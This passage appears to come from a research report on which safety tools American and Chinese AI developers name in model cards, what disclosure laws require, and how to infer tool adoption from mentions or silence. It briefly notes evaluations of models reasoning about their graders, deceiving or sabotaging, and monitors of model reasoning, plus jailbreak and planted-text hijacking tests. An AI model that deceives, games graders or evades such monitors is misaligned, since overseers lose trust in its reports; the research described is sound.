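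SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, both supplies test questions and runs tests itself. OpenAI ran 322 of SecureBio's virology questions and reported a score of 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes. SecureBio ran its own Virology Capabilities Test, probably the same questions, and reported 57.8%, excluding refusals. A researcher who found only "SecureBio" and a percentage could not tell from that alone who ran the test or how refusals were counted.

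### Judges, training data and filters at OpenAI

OpenAI names the judge mainly when the judging itself is being studied. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for signs that Astra was reasoning about its graders. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify working sessions as real or simulated, and as the monitor in tests of whether bad behaviour could be detected from a model's reasoning. All of these are OpenAI's own models. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI explains the scoring rule but doesn't identify what applied it.

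The chapter on training data is three paragraphs long and mentions "diverse datasets" without naming any. The only safety tool OpenAI names as part of training is GPT-Red, whose attacks it used to teach Astra to resist malicious instructions.

For the live service, OpenAI describes classifiers and a new monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and can intervene. OpenAI modelled the monitor on one it uses for its own staff.

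OpenAI also revised the card on three dates in September. It corrected health scores after finding it had set up a test wrongly, updated some alignment tests and added appendices on other products. Anyone who searches the card for tool names should record the date.

### Anthropic and Google

The Future of Life Institute's entry for Anthropic, which covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the longest list of outside partners. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped build long virology tasks, Irregular supplied 23 private hacking challenges, and Carnegie Mellon University worked on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. Anthropic devoted about 65 pages of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card to whether the model deceives or sabotages, with replications by UK AISI and Apollo.

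Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among its hacking evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore now share at least two public benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Of the other two names, OSS-Fuzz is Google's project for finding bugs in open-source software, and Firefox 147 is the version of a web browser under attack. A program that collected every capitalised name from the list would record a browser as a safety tool.

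A model card can also depend on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its conclusions partly by comparison with Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed, so someone tracing the tests behind Opus 5 would need both cards.

Google described its dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro in about nine pages of its model card, and the Future of Life Institute could still identify most of them. They include WMDP, three parts of the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, and hacking puzzles from InterCode-CTF and Hack the Box. Google also ran five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and left out two because they needed internet access. Details like these let others repeat a test. Google put the method for its tests of stealth and situational awareness (for example, whether a model understands that it is being tested) in a separate paper, so a search of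 the card alone would miss it.

SecureBio's virology questions are the closest thing to a common safety test in these documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all used them, but their scores aren't comparable because Google made the questions single-choice, xAI kept only the text, and OpenAI gave credit only for picking every correct statement and no wrong ones.

Many of the tools American developers name are also private, so Chinese developers couldn't adopt them. Irregular doesn't publish its challenges, and OpenAI withheld a set of 60 biology questions it built with Gryphon Scientific so that models couldn't learn the answers.

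### Meta before and after Llama

Meta is the American developer whose model card names guard models. The Llama 4 card, reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists three of Meta's own tools, Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, as protections that developers "should deploy" with the model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the company designed Llama Guard 4 to work with the Llama 4 models. The card's advice is for people who build on Llama and doesn't cover Meta's own apps.

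Meta discloses much less about testing and training. The card's red-teaming passage, as copied by ConductAtlas (a site that records company policy documents), describes "recurring red teaming exercises" whose lessons went into Meta's benchmarks and "safety tuning datasets", but it names neither the tools nor the datasets. Protect AI, a security company that sells a red-teaming product, says in its *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment* that Meta built an automated attacker called GOAT for red teaming. If so, Meta's main red-teaming tool was also its own.

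The Transparency Index gave Llama 4 no points for naming its public training datasets or the sources of its human-written and synthetic data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* does list 7.38 million hours of chip time and 1,999 tons of carbon emissions, both from the model card. Stanford CRFM lists Meta among the companies that submitted their own reports, so Meta had the chance to fill the gaps. The index team had to write the reports on Anthropic and xAI without those companies' help.

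In April 2026, Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and began publishing much longer documents. It promised reports that would explain its risk assessments, its test results and where its evaluations fell short. The first, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. The later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* runs to more than 110 pages. Several of them record the model's answers to interview questions about its own training data, which is an unusual subject for a safety report. These answers don't replace a list of that data.

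Meta tested Muse Spark with an outside tool, and Irregular tested it with tools of its own. *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), from the University of Maryland's computing institute, UMIACS, reports that Meta's staff used PropensityBench, a framework led by the university that puts a model under simulated pressure. This counts as adoption. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a run on two of the company's private suites, so Meta can quote the results but didn't use the tools.

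Meta may be releasing Muse models before publishing their safety reports. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026. A search in early October found no safety report for that version, which is weak evidence that none exists.

### xAI and the missing card

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that other laboratories had come under criticism for late reports, while xAI seemed to have skipped the step. The company said it had tested the model internally. Its card is dated 20 August, about five weeks after the article. For those five weeks, anyone checking Grok 4's release documents would have found no safety tools, and would have been wrong to conclude that xAI used none.

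Since then, xAI has published cards regularly. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) names AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with software tools, and AgentDojo, which tests whether planted text can hijack it. To test ordinary refusals, xAI uses its own set of prompts. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes it as several thousand prompts in six languages, graded by "a separate model" that xAI doesn't identify. As with Kimi K2, the grader could be another company's model.

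xAI says a little more about training. For Grok 4.20, it used synthetic data and data from its own service, had the model produce attacks on itself, and applied techniques like those of Yuan and colleagues (2025), probably the OpenAI paper on "safe completions". That would be a borrowed method, like DeepSeek's use of constitutional AI, and not a borrowed tool. xAI trained its live filters on the same kinds of data, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which makes it one of the few developers to explain where its filter came from.

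More recent cards are longer. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has separate sections on jailbreaks, child safety and weapons, and includes a test called MASK-Rectified, apparently a corrected version of MASK. In the card for Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, xAI names the coding tool Cursor as a source of anonymised records it used as extra training data to improve coding. xAI was vaguer about the safety data for Grok 4.20, much as DeepSeek was about R1's.

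### Chinese tools in American documents

The search found no safety tool from a Chinese organisation in the American documents. It covered the Astra card's chapters on training, safety, robustness, alignment, monitoring and capabilities, and the dangerous-capability tests that the Future of Life Institute lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok 4. It also covered xAI's accounts of refusal testing for Grok 4.1 and 4.20. Neither Qwen3Guard nor Peking University's BeaverTails appears in any of them.

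Chinese models do appear. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do AI research by giving it three small open-weight models to improve, two of which were Alibaba's Qwen3 base models. OpenAI treats the ability to do AI research as a possible source of severe risk, so this was a safety assessment, but the Qwen models were only there for Astra to improve. A search for the word "Chinese" would also find xAI's refusal prompts, where it refers only to the language.

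The null result is most informative about testing. These documents list dozens of outside tests, and a Chinese one would probably have appeared if any of the companies had relied on it for dangerous capabilities. The result is almost uninformative about guard models, because only Meta named any, and those were its own. An American company could be cleaning its data with Qwen3Guard without mentioning it in its model card. Qwen3Guard's report also came out after all five models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, so only the Astra card and the later Grok cards could have mentioned it.

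### The two countries compared

The table sorts outside tools into the five roles. Where the documents name only the developers' own tools, it lists those instead. A dash means that the documents discussed here gave no example.

| Developer and model | Cited only | Someone else's run | Developer's own test | Training | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | – | Gray Swan, UK AISI, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-bench Pro, SRE-Bench, WMDP, ProtocolQA, SecureBio's questions; some judges named, all OpenAI's | GPT-Red (own); datasets unnamed | Own classifiers and monitor |
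| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | UK AISI, Apollo | SecureBio's tests, LAB-Bench, Cybench, CyberGym, Irregular's challenges | – | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | SecureBio's questions, LAB-Bench, WMDP, InterCode-CTF, Hack the Box, RE-Bench | – | – |
| Meta, Llama 4 | – | – | Unnamed | "Safety tuning datasets", unnamed | Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield (own), recommended to users |
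| Meta, Muse Spark | – | Irregular | PropensityBench | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 | Yuan and colleagues (method) | – | WMDP, BioLP-Bench, SecureBio's questions, CyBench, MASK, AgentHarm, AgentDojo; judge unnamed | Own data | Own filters |

American developers write far more about safety than Chinese developers do. They also name many more outside tests, especially for biology and hacking, but the naming gap is confined to tests. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, the entries for DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max read "Not Mentioned" under all four headings: biological and chemical risk, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research, and scheming. Zhipu gets credit only for testing the same version of GLM-4.6 that it released. Meta's Llama 4 also has no entry under two of the headings, so the divide isn't strictly between the two countries.

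The Chinese documents are at least as informative as the American ones about training data, judges and filters. Alibaba named WildJailbreak as an outside safety dataset it used in training, while none of the American documents discussed here names one. DeepSeek printed its filter's rules, and both Chinese companies named outside judges. All these details about the Chinese companies came from a guard-model paper and a peer-reviewed supplement.

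The two groups also name different tools. The Chinese developers named HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and WildGuard, which deal with harmful answers in conversation. In the documents above, American companies mostly test conversation with private prompts and name outside tools when testing for weapons, hacking and deception. HarmBench, though American, doesn't appear in the Astra card's chapters on safety and robustness.

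## Why do developers leave tool names out, and what would change that?

Developers rarely explain why they left a tool out, so most of the suggested reasons are guesses. The two with decent evidence are that developers write model cards mainly to show what a model can do, and that Chinese companies tend to treat safety as a duty they owe to regulators. Developers may also want to hide their filters from attackers, or find it awkward to admit that they rely on a rival's tools, but there is little evidence that either concern has determined what goes into a card. Neither the European Union's documentation form nor California's disclosure law requires developers to name their guard models, safety datasets or red-teaming tools, and New York's law appears to follow California's.

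### Cards that advertise

Chae and colleagues report that developers have mostly used model cards to describe performance, while the sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional and often underdeveloped. Earlier studies they cite had similar findings. Developers may leave out the names of safety tools because naming them does little to show what a model can do. This is an inference, but the companies' behaviour supports it. Alibaba named half a dozen foreign guard models when presenting its own, and DeepSeek, in a table meant to show how capable V3 was, recorded the exact version of GPT-4 that judged the model's open-ended answers.

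Better documentation doesn't seem to bring a developer more users, either. In the 500-card survey, downloads had almost no relation to the amount of safety vocabulary, and Chae and colleagues conclude that documentation isn't "demand-driven". The survey compared different models at one moment, so it can't show whether improving a model's card would change its downloads. But those figures give a company no commercial reason to spend a week on its safety section.

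Some developers may omit tool names without deciding to. The original model card form and Hugging Face's metadata have no field for a guard model or attack software, and the engineer who ran the tool may work in a different department from the person who wrote the card. This is conjecture, but it would explain why a company can be precise about its coding benchmarks and vague about safety in the same document.

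### Keeping filters from attackers

Naming a filter may make it easier to defeat. If a chat service runs a guard model that anyone can download, an attacker who knows which one can test thousands of wordings on their own copy until one gets through. The service would see only the final attempt. If the developer built the filter itself and never released it, the name is almost no help to an attacker. The argument for withholding names is therefore strongest for open guard models such as Llama Guard, which also matter most for tracing adoption.

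It works much less well for other tools. An attacker gains little from learning that a developer tested its model on Do-Not-Answer, or that GPT-4o graded the answers. Naming a training dataset is riskier, since its contents might reveal which attacks the model never saw, but Alibaba named WildJailbreak.

California's legislature evidently took the general concern seriously. Its 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, allows developers to black out parts of their safety documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. The law doesn't show that any company has left out a guard model for this reason, and none of the developers discussed so far has said so. DeepSeek published its filter's rules but held back the keyword list, and OpenAI named the firm that helped build the biology questions it withheld. A developer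 can usually keep a tool's contents secret and still disclose that it used the tool.

### Licences and rivals

A Chinese developer could have several reasons to keep quiet about American tools. If it used an American model to write or rank its training data, saying so would invite the accusation that it had copied a rival's model. DeepSeek had to answer that accusation when *Nature*'s referees reviewed the R1 paper. It is also legally unclear whether people may use a model's outputs to train other models. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, partly to clarify this. Meta's licence for Llama 4 prohibits some uses, and a developer that breaks those terms can lose the licence. A company unsure whether its use was allowed might prefer not to mention it.

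Politics could also affect whether Chinese developers name their tools. Export controls and American blacklists are now the main grievance of Chinese technology companies, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the Asia Society's collection of accounts from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off such lists. A company in that position might avoid drawing attention to its use of American software, or it might mention American safety tools to look responsible, and it is hard to tell which is more likely.

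All of this is conjecture, and the evidence on testing goes against it. DeepSeek named GPT-4o as the judge for its safety tests, even though OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, was the company most likely to accuse it of copying. Moonshot named Promptfoo, and Alibaba named both an American dataset and an American judge.

The explanation is more plausible for training. DeepSeek did not disclose who or what ranked the answers used in R1's harmlessness training, and using an American model for that would have been far more embarrassing than using an American judge in a test. But DeepSeek was just as vague about the maths and coding problems it trained on, so it may be reluctant to discuss training data in general.

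### Safety as compliance in China

The evidence is better for an explanation that applies only to Chinese developers. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to the Asia Society's collection, writes that leading Chinese laboratories "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts close to the regulators described safety as mostly a matter of security and information control. Regulators want AI-generated text to follow state content rules and avoid politically sensitive subjects. They pay less attention to weapons, and the laboratories hardly consider the possibility of losing control of an AI system. Developers follow the rules and already find them burdensome.

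A company that thinks of safety this way considers its duty done once the regulator is satisfied, so it has little reason to repeat the details in a model card. American tools would also be of limited use in satisfying the regulator, as Alibaba's test on political material suggested.

Graylin bases his account on conversations with unnamed people at one conference. Several of them argued that American limits on chip exports make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing. If that is true, some Chinese release documents name no safety tools because the developers ran few safety tests. But these speakers also wanted the limits lifted, so they had an interest in making that argument.

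*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, quotes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. According to the interview, China's rules for the most advanced models don't require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". If a developer skips red-teaming because the rules don't require it, it has no red-teaming tool to report.

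Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society's collection, left the same conference more hopeful. He describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that test AI systems. The most technically capable is probably the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. It runs OpenCompass, a public platform with hundreds of tests for language models and models that handle images. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory also builds its own models, so some of the models it tests come from its rivals. The two accounts are compatible, since Graylin was mostly describing companies and Triolo research institutes.

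### A state-backed tester that withholds names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It helps set national AI standards and has run safety tests on Chinese models since April 2024. Companies registered for its 2026 round, and CAICT planned to test their models in June and July, issue certificates and publish results. The tests include coding models, AI smartphones and platforms for building models.

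CAICT's published results are hard to use to fill in what Chinese companies leave out of their cards. Ding went through about half of the report that CAICT published in November 2025 and found that it had anonymised most of its results. CAICT reported, for example, that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. DeepSeek-R1 and several other models fit that description. CAICT did name R1 in another test, which it ran with the financial technology company Ant Group. About 6% of R1's reasoning fell into sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of "content security risk".

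CAICT has disclosed more about its tests of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. People without expert knowledge got working attack code out of them in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attacks. CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Even with the companies named, readers can learn little about any one of them from these totals. At least five of Alibaba's models must have been rated medium or high, since eleven models were and only six came from the other two companies. Zhipu's four could all have been rated low or controllable, or all medium or high.

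A table that named every model would help buyers compare them, but it wouldn't show which tools the companies use. CAICT tests how a model behaves, and it can test an open-weight model without asking the developer anything. The report notes that Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus on extreme risks and malicious intent. A Chinese company preparing for CAICT's tests would therefore have limited use for American tests.

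### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them. They can meet this duty by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a documentation form. The form, set out in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), covers the model's size, energy use, training process and data, among other things, but has no field for a guard model or red-teaming software.

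Some of the form's fields could still lead a developer to name a safety tool. One asks how the developer obtained its training, testing and validation data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data" and any models that generated synthetic data. A company that used GPT-4o to label its training examples should arguably mention it there. Another field covers methods for detecting illegal or otherwise unsuitable material in the data, where a company could mention that it cleaned its data with Llama Guard. But the form calls for descriptions of a few hundred words, and "we used an automated classifier" would probably be enough. For the origin of its data, a developer only has to tick a box such as "Publicly available datasets".

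The public doesn't see the answers. The fields on labelling and unsuitable material are only for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, which get the information only when the AI Office requests it for a stated purpose and must keep it confidential. The code merely encourages developers to consider publishing what they have documented. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years, so a regulator could later ask for the record of how a company labelled its data.

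Many open-weight models are exempt from even these documentation duties. The exemption covers models under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes information about the architecture and use, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A small Qwen model under the Apache licence would probably qualify, while a much larger one might not.

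According to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, signatories of the code that develop models with systemic risk must also send the AI Office a separate safety and security report. Filtering training data is one of the safeguards the code treats as appropriate, so the AI Office may learn a good deal about how companies do it. This information would again go to the regulator.

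### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a company that releases a new frontier model to publish a transparency report on its website with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies may put all of this in a system card or model card. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public disclosure with Europe, where similar information goes to regulators.

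None of these items is the name of a tool. A company could comply by reporting that it had tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, found the risk acceptable and brought in two outside evaluators. The law also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. It doesn't cover most of what Llama Guard and Do-Not-Answer deal with, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm.

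SB 53 has two provisions that would be useful if companies had to name their safety tools. First, a company that redacts part of a document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Companies can currently leave out the name of a guard model without explanation, because the law doesn't require the name and so the omission doesn't count as a redaction. Second, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. A company that claimed to block weapons questions with a filter it didn't run could be breaking the law.

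The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Chae and colleagues expect it to exclude most open-weight models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. That version closely follows California's law, with a few differences, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026), a news summary based on law firms' analyses, describes a transparency report much like California's, which includes the release date, languages and types of output. One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY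 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might be able to require more detail about safety tools without a new law, although Hochul's main complaint about the original bill was that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough.

### China's assessments

China has regulated chatbots longer than either state. Its 2023 interim measures on AI-generated content provided the basis for checks before and after a service launches, and regulators have set up procedures to assess a model's security. These checks focus on prohibited and politically sensitive content. Neither Graylin and colleagues nor ChinAI describes the paperwork, so it is unclear whether a developer has to tell the regulator which filter or dataset it uses.

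| Rules | Must the developer name a guard model, safety dataset or red-teaming tool? | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | No, though the fields on data labelling and unsuitable material could bring out a name | Regulators on request, in confidence |
| California, SB 53 | No | The public, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Apparently not | The public |
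| China, security assessments | Unclear | The government |

### A template with more of the right boxes

The template that Chae and colleagues drafted would get more information from developers than any of these rules would. It would be public, and they designed it to fit alongside the EU form. Besides the fields for judges and outside models, it has a table of safety-training stages in which the developer marks whether feedback came from people, an AI model or both. If an AI model scored answers during training, the developer names the model and its provider, and estimates how much of its feedback people checked. A section on red-teaming records whether the testers were staff or outsiders, how many there were, how they attacked the model, and whether the developer acted on what they found.

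The next table shows how the template would have worked for DeepSeek-R1, using what DeepSeek later disclosed in *Nature*.

| Field | What DeepSeek could have entered | What a reader still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Model that gave AI feedback | Whatever model ranked the harmlessness answers, if one did | Nothing important |
| Safety-specific tuning | "Yes" | Where the 12,000 harmlessness questions came from |
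| Jailbreak test set and success rate | Its own 2,232 templates; 85.9% without the filter | Whether DeepSeek had collected the templates from others |
| Judge model | GPT-4o | Nothing important |
| Filtering | "Yes" for the website, "no" for the download | That V3 does the checking |

The template would have revealed the judge months before the *Nature* paper did, and could also have shown who ranked the harmlessness answers. It would have done little to identify a dataset, a filter or attack software, because a developer can complete those lines with a tick or a general description. Moonshot could have listed "Crescendo" as a method without mentioning Promptfoo. The fix is small, since each of those three lines only needs a space for the tool's name and version and an option for "none from outside".

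The template from Chae and colleagues is voluntary and covers only open-weight models. They suggest that platforms such as Hugging Face could give developers who complete it badges or a better position in search results. Such rewards may be necessary, because the researchers' own survey suggests developers gain little from better cards. They also want the answers in a format that software can read, so that a model's record can be passed on to models derived from it. A cryptographic signature would show whether anyone had altered the card.

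### System cards and bills of materials

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "hazard-aware system card" with a running record of which safety flaws people have found in an AI system and which of those the developer has fixed. Each flaw would get its own identifier, as security holes in ordinary software already do. The card would also record the origin of the training data.

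Assigning identifiers to flaws in safety tools wouldn't require developers to name the tools they use, but it could lead some to do so. Suppose researchers found a phrase that makes a popular guard model label anything as safe, and the flaw got an identifier. Every developer that used the guard model would then have a reason to announce that its service was affected, or that it had installed the fix. Software companies routinely make such announcements, often about components their customers had never heard of. It is uncertain whether AI developers would do the same for a filter they had never mentioned.

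A bill of materials is a more direct way to list components. In software, it is a machine-readable list of a program's parts, including those from other suppliers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues have suggested linking an equivalent list for AI to the model card. Researchers could then search thousands of lists for "Llama Guard" without reading the cards or guessing which heading a developer had put it under.

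Such a list would cover tools that become part of the product, such as a live filter and, if it extended to training data, a safety dataset. It would be a poor place for HarmBench or Promptfoo, which developers use for testing and don't ship with the product. Developers already name tests far more often than filters or datasets, so the list would still cover much of what their cards omit. But it would have to cover the hosted service as well as the download, because a list for the downloadable R1 could truthfully omit the risk control system.

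### Journal review

Peer review is the only remedy that has produced a result, since DeepSeek's safety report followed referees' comments on the R1 paper. Unlike a form, a referee can read a vague answer and ask for a better one. *Nature*'s referees still let several omissions through, including the source of the harmlessness data.

Peer review is also too slow and too rare to be the main remedy. The paper came out eight months after the model, and developers now replace their leading models about that often. Review also happens only when a company wants a journal publication, and DeepSeek published its V4 report without one. Review is most useful as a source of questions that others can copy. A hosting platform could ask every developer the same questions on the day of release.

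### Objections and replies

Disclosure takes work and doesn't always help anyone. Chae and colleagues cite research on nutrition labels and privacy notices, which often fail to inform their intended readers and can push aside more useful information. They answer that model cards have readers with more expertise, and that developers who disclose too little voluntarily may end up with stricter laws. This answer is convincing for large companies but less so for someone who adapts a Qwen model in their spare time, because the template expects new safety tests after every significant change. Naming tools takes much less work than running tests, so it would be reasonable to ask small developers only for that.

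The worry about attackers justifies, at most, keeping live filters secret, and a rule could allow for that. Developers could publicly name their test sets, judges and training data, and give the name of a guard model to a regulator in confidence, as the EU form already allows for other details. In public, they could follow California's method by stating that they run an outside guard model and are withholding its name for security reasons. Attackers would gain little from that statement, but researchers would still learn that the company had adopted someone else's filter.

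The hardest objection to answer is that nobody checks what developers report. Developers want to present themselves well, so they could list respected tools just for show. Chae and colleagues discuss this as "safetywashing" and hope that outside audits and community testing will keep developers honest. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that without mandatory outside verification California will be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the state's expert report on frontier AI, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited the tobacco industry's record of misleading the public.

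The objection is weaker for tests, because outsiders can repeat them on published weights. Checking claims about training data and hosted filters requires an auditor with access to the company's systems. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but it doesn't require them to give an auditor that access.

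## What does a mention, or a silence, prove about adoption?

No rule requires developers to name their safety tools, and nobody checks the names they do give, so outsiders have to infer which developers use which tools from incomplete documents. How much they can infer depends mainly on the naming rate, the probability that a developer who uses a tool says so in its release documents. Nobody has measured this rate for safety tools, so the inputs in the worked examples below are illustrative.

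### What silence proves

Suppose 500 of 1,000 developers use a certain guard model and the naming rate is 0.3. Then 150 of the users name the tool in their release documents and 350 don't. The 500 non-users have nothing to name, so 850 sets of documents don't mention the tool, and 350 of those, or 41%, come from developers who use it. The chance that a developer uses the tool therefore falls only from 50% to 41% when its documents don't mention it.

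The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the chance that a developer uses the tool, as the reader judged it before looking (the prior), and let s be the naming rate. The chance that a developer uses the tool and doesn't name it is p(1 − s). The chance that a developer doesn't name it, for whatever reason, is 1 − ps, because the only ones who name it are users who choose to. Dividing the first by the second gives:

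chance of use after silence = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Naming rate (s) | Users who don't name the tool | All developers who don't name it | Chance of use after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 550 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 350 | 850 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 475 | 975 | 49% |

If a developer doesn't mention a safety tool, that is good evidence that it didn't use the tool when it nearly always names the tools it uses, but almost no evidence when it rarely names them.

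A developer can name some kinds of outside tools more often than others. American companies list dozens of outside tests but hardly ever name a filter from another company. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an American company uses a given Chinese tool, and that the company names 70% of the outside tests it uses and 5% of the outside filters. If the company's documents don't mention the tool, the chance drops to 7% if the tool is a test, but only to 19% if it is a filter.

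Repeated silence is weaker evidence against adoption than it seems, because companies reuse wording from one model card to the next. If a developer with a naming rate of 0.3 released three models and decided separately what to write for each, three silences would lower the chance of use from 50% to 26%. If it made one decision for all three cards, the silences would count as only one, and the chance would still be 41%.

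A developer can also end the uncertainty by stating that it used no other outside tool, as in the invented Larch entry. If readers believe that statement, the naming rate for the document is 1, and the chance that the developer used an unnamed outside tool falls to zero.

### What a mention proves

A developer can mention a tool without using it, as DeepSeek did when it quoted scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Let f be the chance that a developer who doesn't use the tool mentions it anyway. With 500 users, a naming rate of 0.3 and an f of 0.05, 150 users and 25 non-users mention the tool. The chance that a developer who mentions it uses it is 150 out of 175, or 86%:

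chance of use after a mention = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The share of mentions that are false differs from f. In this example f is 5%, but 14% of the mentions are false. The gap widens for tools that few developers use. If only 100 of the 1,000 developers used the tool, 30 of them would name it, and so would 45 of the 900 non-users. Only 40% of the mentions would then come from users. This matters for anyone looking for an unexpected result, such as an American laboratory using a Chinese guard model.

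The remedy is to read the sentence around the name. A keyword search counts citations along with actual use, so its f is high. Counting only explicit statements of use might lower f to 0.005, which would raise the 40% to 87%.

Careful reading won't remove every error. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) followed the links in the documentation of 26 code-writing models and found that some led to evidence about a different model or version. A developer's statement may also be boilerplate. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found the same statement about the use of AI in 95 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The statement had all the details reviewers might expect, but the papers were unrelated, so it probably didn't describe what each team had done.

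### Why a count of mentions is a minimum

Suppose a researcher reads model cards from 20 developers and finds that 3 name Llama Guard. The other 17 may use it without saying so. If the 3 mentions reflect real use, the true number could be anything from 3 to 20, so the researcher should report that at least 15% of these developers use Llama Guard, rather than 15%.

With a naming rate, the researcher could estimate the number of users by dividing the number of mentions by the rate. At a rate of 0.3, 3 mentions suggest about 10 users. At 0.15, they suggest that all 20 developers use the tool.

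Even a researcher who knew that the mention rate was exactly 0.3 would be very unsure how many developers used Llama Guard, because 20 is a small sample. If all 20 did, there would be an 11% chance of seeing three or fewer mentions. If only 5 did, there would be a 16% chance of seeing three or more. Three mentions would therefore be plausible in either case.

False mentions also make the count less reliable as a minimum for adoption. If none of the 20 developers used the tool but each had a 5% chance of mentioning it anyway (f = 0.05), there would be a 64% chance of at least one mention. The count is a safe minimum only if the researcher has checked that the wording of each mention establishes use.

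### Why comparing countries misleads

Suppose that half the developers in each of two countries use a tool. Those who use it name it in their release documents 60% of the time in the first country and 10% of the time in the second. The tool would appear in 30% of the first country's release documents and 5% of the second's. It would look six times as popular in the first country, although use is the same.

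A tool can even be mentioned more often in the country where fewer developers use it. If 20% of developers in the first country used the tool and 60% in the second, the survey would find it in 12% of documents from the first and 6% from the second.

A larger survey wouldn't remove the error, because it comes from the difference in naming rates and is the same in 20 documents as in 20,000. A sixfold gap in mentions shows a gap in use only if the naming rate in the country with more mentions is less than six times the other country's. That is plausible in many cases, but the researcher has to argue for it.

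The study of conference papers, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, has the same problem. It reports that 64% of papers submitted to ICLR had a statement about AI use, compared with 40% of papers at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Although researchers at the two conferences work in neighbouring fields, the percentages don't show whether those at ICLR used AI more or were more willing to declare it.

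American developers name most of their tools in model or system cards, while Chinese developers name most of theirs in papers. A survey limited to one kind of document would therefore undercount adoption in one of the two countries.

### What data could estimate the naming rate

To estimate a naming rate, a researcher has to identify a tool's users from sources other than the documents being studied. Researchers have done this, at least roughly, in four related areas.

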